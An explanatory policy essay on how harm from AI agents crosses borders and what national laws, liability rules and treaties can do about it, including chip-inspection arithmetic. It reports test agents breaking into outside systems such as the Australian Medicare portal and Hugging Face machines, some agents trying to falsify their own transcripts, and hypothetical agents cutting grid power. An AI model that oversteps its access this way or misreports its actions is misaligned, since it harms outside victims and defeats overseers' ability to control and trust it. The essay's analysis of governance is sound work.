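OpenAI says governments and universities were among those affected partly because research tasks often direct models to authoritative public sources. The victims' locations therefore depended largely on what questions OpenAI had asked and who published the answers. More countries may have been affected than the three known ones, which are only those where a government, a journalist or an outside researcher made a case public.

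### Routes across a border

The simplest way for harm to cross a border is over the internet. The Medicare portal and the German wiki both accepted requests from anywhere, so the agents needed only an internet connection to reach them.

Harm can also spread through shared software and cloud services. OpenAI's internal software store ran on Artifactory, a commercial product made by JFrog. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in it, and OpenAI told JFrog because the same flaw may exist in every other customer's copy. The agents also took credentials from Hugging Face machines in four regions, working partly from their base on Modal's cloud service. A cloud company's customers may be in many countries, so an agent that controls part of the service may be able to harm people far from both the developer and the data centre.

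Financial links can carry losses to people who have never used the system that caused them. Such links spread the 2010 flash crash from futures to shares, and they also exist between countries. In 2007, losses on investments tied to American home loans forced the rescue of IKB, a German bank. None of the agent breaches described here spread through markets, so the evidence for this channel comes from events that did not involve AI agents.

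The last route is to run a copy of the model somewhere else. OpenAI could lock away the research model behind the Hugging Face attack because the company had never released it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that after release, the developer can never withdraw the model or control who uses it, and users can remove its safeguards and run it on private computers.

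AISI is mainly concerned with misuse, but the problem also arises when a model pursues the wrong objective. If a published model turned out to attack other people's systems whenever it got stuck, its developer could publish a corrected version but could not recall the old copies.

### How much time would a limit in one country buy?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability. In April, for example, the American company OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6.

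AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Both results can be right because they cover different abilities and periods.

Suppose the United States stopped its developers from building models more capable than today's best closed ones, and developers elsewhere continued at their current pace. Open-weight models from other countries would reach the American limit after about four months and then pass it. People in the United States could download those models too, unless another rule prevented it. The limit would therefore delay the first system beyond that level by about four months, both in the United States and elsewhere.

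The delay could be longer than four months. That figure comes from a period when the leaders were still advancing, and followers might slow down without a leader whose published methods they can learn from or whose models' answers they can train on. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April. But a limit in one country might send money and researchers to its competitors, which would shorten the delay.

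Four months can still help defenders prepare. AISI says they can use the best closed models during the lag to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But four months is a short time to fix much of the world's software, especially when Services Australia did not hear about a flaw in one portal for nearly three months.

### What is hard to move

The finished model is a file, but training a leading one takes advanced chips, a great deal of electricity, very large data centres and experienced staff. These are much harder to move or hide than a file, and only a few places have them all. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. American companies developed the highest-scoring models in Epoch AI's data.

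This gives a few states far more leverage than others. A government with a large data centre on its territory can inspect it or cut off its power, and one that hosts a chip supplier can restrict exports. Australia had less leverage in responding to the Medicare breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing. He did speak to Albanese by phone, and Kwon flew in from the United States.

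Australian cybersecurity agencies want companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in Australia, so that the government gains "access and influence" over leading systems. But in written submissions to the committee, both companies said encouraging local training would require changes to Australian copyright law. A country without such access and influence may therefore have to make concessions to get it.

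FutureFive Australia's *OpenAI unveils nationwide AI push & skills drive for Australia* (2025) reports that OpenAI plans a large AI campus near Sydney. Hosting the campus would give Australia power over the computers there, but not over copies of the same model in other countries.

Controlling chips also works less well against developers who are catching up than against those in the lead. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which was released five months earlier, though it labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. The two models had similar scores, 148.2 and 150.0. A limit on training computing set just below the amount used for GPT-5 would have allowed Kimi K2.5.

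Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Countries that control chips and data centres can therefore do more to slow the training of new leading models than to contain models that are already public.

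### Harms that would stay local

Some harm would not spread. Suppose the agent on the power grid can reach only the grid's own controls, and it disconnects the district with old cables. The people who live there lose electricity, but nobody abroad does. A wider blackout might still stop at the border, depending on the grid. Australia's grid isn't connected to any other country's, while Germany's is part of a network that covers much of Europe.

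Harm does sometimes stay where the system is built. The American healthcare software that underestimated Black patients' needs harmed American patients. The direct damage from the Medicare breach was also local, since it affected one statistics portal that the agency could take offline.

A local harm can still be a catastrophe. A long blackout in one country could kill thousands of people who depend on medical equipment, heating or clean water, even if no other country lost power. If other countries run their grids with copies of the same model, each could have its own blackout unless its operators learn of the first failure in time.

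## What can one country's laws do, and what needs agreement between countries?

A country can regulate companies that operate on its territory or sell to people there. It has much less power over a company that does neither, even if that company's AI agents harm the country's citizens. Many laws on advanced AI also apply only when a developer offers a model to customers. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running on an internal OpenAI model, so even a law that covered foreign sellers might not have applied.

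| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it reach a developer abroad? | Does it protect a victim abroad? | Before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | Only indirectly | Mostly before |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Yes, if California can take it to court | Only indirectly | Both |
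| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Yes, if it develops, deploys or operates the model partly in New York | Only indirectly | Both, from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise only | No | Only indirectly | Before |
| China's generative AI measures | Services for the public in mainland China | Authorities can block its service | No | Before |
| EU product liability rules | Manufacturers and importers | Yes, if the product is on the EU market | Depends on which country's law applies | After |
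| Duty of due diligence | States | Through its government | Through the victim's government | Before in principle, usually after in practice |

### Selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

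These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control among four risks that they must always assess.

The threshold is a rough guide to danger. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. Moonshot reported that its open-weight Kimi K2 used 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion fragments, which gives

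$$6\times(32\times10^{9})\times(15.5\times10^{12})\approx3.0\times10^{24}$$

That is less than a third of the EU threshold. Later versions were trained further, and K2.5 scored nearly as well as GPT-5. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list, but only after it recognises the danger.

The Act less clearly covers models that a company is still testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". An agent loose on the live internet might count as such testing, although the drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind.

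The Act aims to protect people in the EU. Australians may benefit anyway, because a developer that makes a model safer for Europe will often sell the same version everywhere. But the developer could keep the model out of Europe, and then the Act would give the Commission little power over it.

### American states and a voluntary accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. These summaries address some of the risks that the EU Act may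 miss.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be about $600 million.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it might not have qualified. Requiring injury is a weakness in an early-warning system, because the most useful warnings come before anyone is hurt.

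New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia 29 days later. If the breach had been reportable, the report would have been due by 27 August under California's 15-day limit, or by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit. But it would have gone to officials in those states, and neither law requires a developer to warn a victim abroad.

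These laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Trump administration's approach relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI, which Trump calls "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with good access could find problems that a company would leave out of its reports. However, the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It also does not cover developers that did not sign, including all Chinese developers.

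### China controls access to the public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked.

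This gives China more control before release than any American law gives the United States. But the Measures mostly concern the content a service might produce for the Chinese public, and they exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to that public. They would not cover an attack by a Chinese developer's internal agent on a server in Kenya, although Chinese computer crime laws might.

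In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published a second version of their AI safety governance framework, which discusses loss of control much more directly than the first. The framework is guidance, so developers have no legal duty to follow it.

### Paying for the damage

Liability law instead gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for harm. The EU's product liability directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that a defect caused the damage but need not prove that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

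Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for products supplied commercially, so it would not have helped Services Australia or Hugging Face. They could bring an ordinary negligence claim, but the best evidence would be in the developer's records.

The main US computer-crime statute punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. If an AI agent chose the target without its developer knowing, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone who had that intention.

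Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could reduce this gap, provided that insurers can pay the claims. For the worst outcomes, liability that applies only after the harm gives a developer too little reason to prevent it.

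### When is a state responsible for a private company?

A government whose citizens suffer harm from abroad can also make a claim against the other state. The two classic cases concern smoke and sea mines.

A privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes such injury in another state, if the consequences are serious and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. It held Canada responsible and set up a system to control the smelter's emissions. But Canada had already agreed by treaty to accept arbitration, and no state that hosts an AI developer has made a comparable promise about the developer's AI agents.

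In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, which ruled on the Corfu Channel case in 1949, never established who had laid the mines. It found that Albania must have known about them, because Albania watched the channel closely, and that Albania should have warned the ships. The court held that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

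Lawyers call this duty "due diligence". A state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm from its territory, but it doesn't have to guarantee that none will occur. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the court said the duty includes enforcing rules against private companies. So a government that required developers to isolate dangerous tests, and checked that they did, might fulfil its duty even if an agent escaped.

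How far this duty covers computers is disputed. The UN's International Law Commission, which drafts statements of international law, limited its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm to harm caused through "physical consequences". That could perhaps include a blackout, but probably not a stolen file. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with computers. The United States, where many leading AI developers work, has said it does not see enough evidence of a general legal duty of due diligence in this area.

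Under the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's act counts as the state's own if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Licensing a company or hosting its data centre is not enough, so the Medicare breach was not an act of the United States on the known facts. It could have been one if a ministry had run the agent itself, because a state is responsible for its officials even when they exceed their orders. No leading case settles whether a state is also responsible for an agent that exceeds its officials' instructions.

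### Why are proof and timing so difficult?

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where direct evidence would be found. The same approach would help the victim of an AI attack, but Albania's knowledge was easier to infer because its lookouts could see the water. A government may have nobody watching what happens inside a private data centre, and an AI agent can finish an attack before its developer notices. Australia would have had difficulty proving that the US government knew about the Medicare breach in June, when even OpenAI apparently did not.

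The incidents of 2026 could strengthen later claims. Governments now know that agents under test have broken into outside systems, so they will find it harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

During an attack, whether a government intended it matters more than who will compensate the victims. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche considered AI agents accessing sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A denial would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. The agents' transcripts might show whether the attack was ordered, but they could contain trade secrets or military information that a government might not want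 to share. They could also be unreliable, since agents at Hugging Face had tried to falsify theirs.

A state harmed by an AI agent from abroad has to decide quickly whether another state is responsible. International law allows it to take limited countermeasures against a state that has wronged it, but not against one that merely hosts a company whose agent has escaped. A government that guesses wrong could break the law itself or start a conflict over an accident.

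### What exists between states?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed on the first day. The treaty is binding, but only on states that go on to ratify it.

The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its rules apply directly to public authorities, while each state has more freedom in how it deals with private companies. It exempts national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use. A conference of the parties reviews how states apply it, but has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. The convention gives states a common framework for managing risks but does not limit what anyone may build.

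The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member state. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed it on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. A briefing creates no legal duties, and the United States and China can each veto any decision that would create them.

Those two countries have begun their own talks on AI. In May, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, when both governments were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The first session took place in New York in September as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

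Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising the exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promising it "in November 2026". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later reported that both sides had confirmed the date as 27 November. There appears to be no public confirmation that the exchange took place.

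The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. This would matter a great deal if both countries kept to it, because controlling weapons is one of the most direct ways an AI with a bad objective could cause mass death. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two still have to decide what counts as a major action.

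The incident channel has similar gaps. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. People involved on the Chinese side seem to recognise the problem. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces an article by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article says that the November talks should define serious loss of control, and that the two countries should settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one of them fails to do so.

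In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact between US and Chinese officials before an emergency. Officials who already know each other are more likely to believe an unwelcome explanation.

But a government can only pass on what it knows, so a hotline between capitals would have carried no warning of the Medicare breach until OpenAI discovered it. The hotline therefore depends on national laws that make developers search for incidents and report them, including those that have not injured anyone. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

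### A treaty to limit the most capable systems

Some people want governments to agree to binding limits. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to prohibit. MIRI, the institute that produced the work on quantilisation, went much further that November and published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely.

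MIRI's draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require monitoring of runs above $10^{22}$. Kimi K2's training run used three times as many operations as the ban would allow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of chips matters. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about $6.3\times10^{15}$ operations a second, so

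$$\frac{10^{24}}{6.3\times10^{15}}\approx1.6\times10^{8}\text{ seconds}\approx5\text{ years}$$

Ten thousand H100s would finish the same run in about three days. Inspectors could therefore ignore small groups of chips and concentrate on large ones, which need a lot of electricity and use chips that very few companies make.

They would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model in their memory. The developer would keep a description of each training run, and inspectors would check that the chips' records matched it. They would not need to examine every chip. If 1 percent of a large stock had taken part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95 percent of the time:

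$$1-0.99^{300}\approx0.95$$

This works only if nobody can erase or fake the records, and if the inspectors know where all the chips are. A country could keep some secret, including chips it bought before the treaty. Inspectors would have to look for these by comparing factory records, power use and intelligence reports.

A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If developers needed a third as much computation each year for the same result, a run of $10^{24}$ operations three years from now would achieve what takes $2.7\times10^{25}$ today. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict some research too. This is the hardest part to verify, because a few people can work on a better training method without a data centre. Many of them would also consider the restriction an attack on science. A training limit would not remove existing open-weight models.

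### Would limits protect everyone, or help a rival?

The Trump administration opposes binding international rules. At the November summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but said the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are being used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

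An American lead in AI can give defenders time to prepare for a rival's AI, but it protects much less against an American agent with the wrong objective. It may even increase that danger if developers test less carefully to stay ahead.

Supporters of national regulation have better arguments than rivalry between countries. A legislature can pass a law without waiting for a rival country to agree, and can amend it if it works badly. Different countries can try different rules. Liability law and insurance can deal with harms that treaty negotiators did not foresee. Companies also know more about their own systems than any inspector does. A bad international rule could be very hard to change, or could protect the largest companies from new competitors.

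The case for a treaty begins with harm that one country causes but another suffers. Suppose two countries would each gain 4 units from developing AI without limits, and that each one's development has an expected cost of 3 to itself and 3 to the other. Either country gains 1 by going ahead, whatever the other does. But if both go ahead, each ends up with

$$4-3-3=-2$$

so both would be better off if both stopped. If the cost at home were 5, each would have reason to stop without a treaty. If each country's development cost only 1 to itself and 1 to the other, both would gain from going ahead. A binding limit is most useful between these extremes, where the total harm is too large to accept but each country's share is too small to make it stop alone.

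The same example shows why verification matters. A country that stops while the other secretly continues ends up with −3, which is worse than if neither had stopped. Critics are right that a limit no one can verify could leave the country that obeys it worse off. Supporters can reply that inspectors need to detect only cheating large enough to matter, as long as they detect it soon enough for the other side to respond. No one has yet tested whether inspectors could do that for AI.

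Politics may be a greater obstacle than verification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by The Straits Times, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States again tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such controls can slow China, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

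China speaks more warmly of international cooperation. But in July Xi urged countries to use open-source AI, so a treaty that restricted open-weight models would require China to make a concession too.

American AI policy could change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. Trump could veto such a law, and a ban in one country would not stop foreign developers from publishing open-weight models.

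Under a narrower agreement, each state could require its developers to report any break-in by their agents within a few days, even if nobody was hurt, and then warn the country concerned. Neither state would have to give up a lead or let inspectors examine its models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent already expects the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents and compare methods of testing models before release. A reporting rule would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, but Australia might have learned of the flaw in mid-August instead of mid-September.
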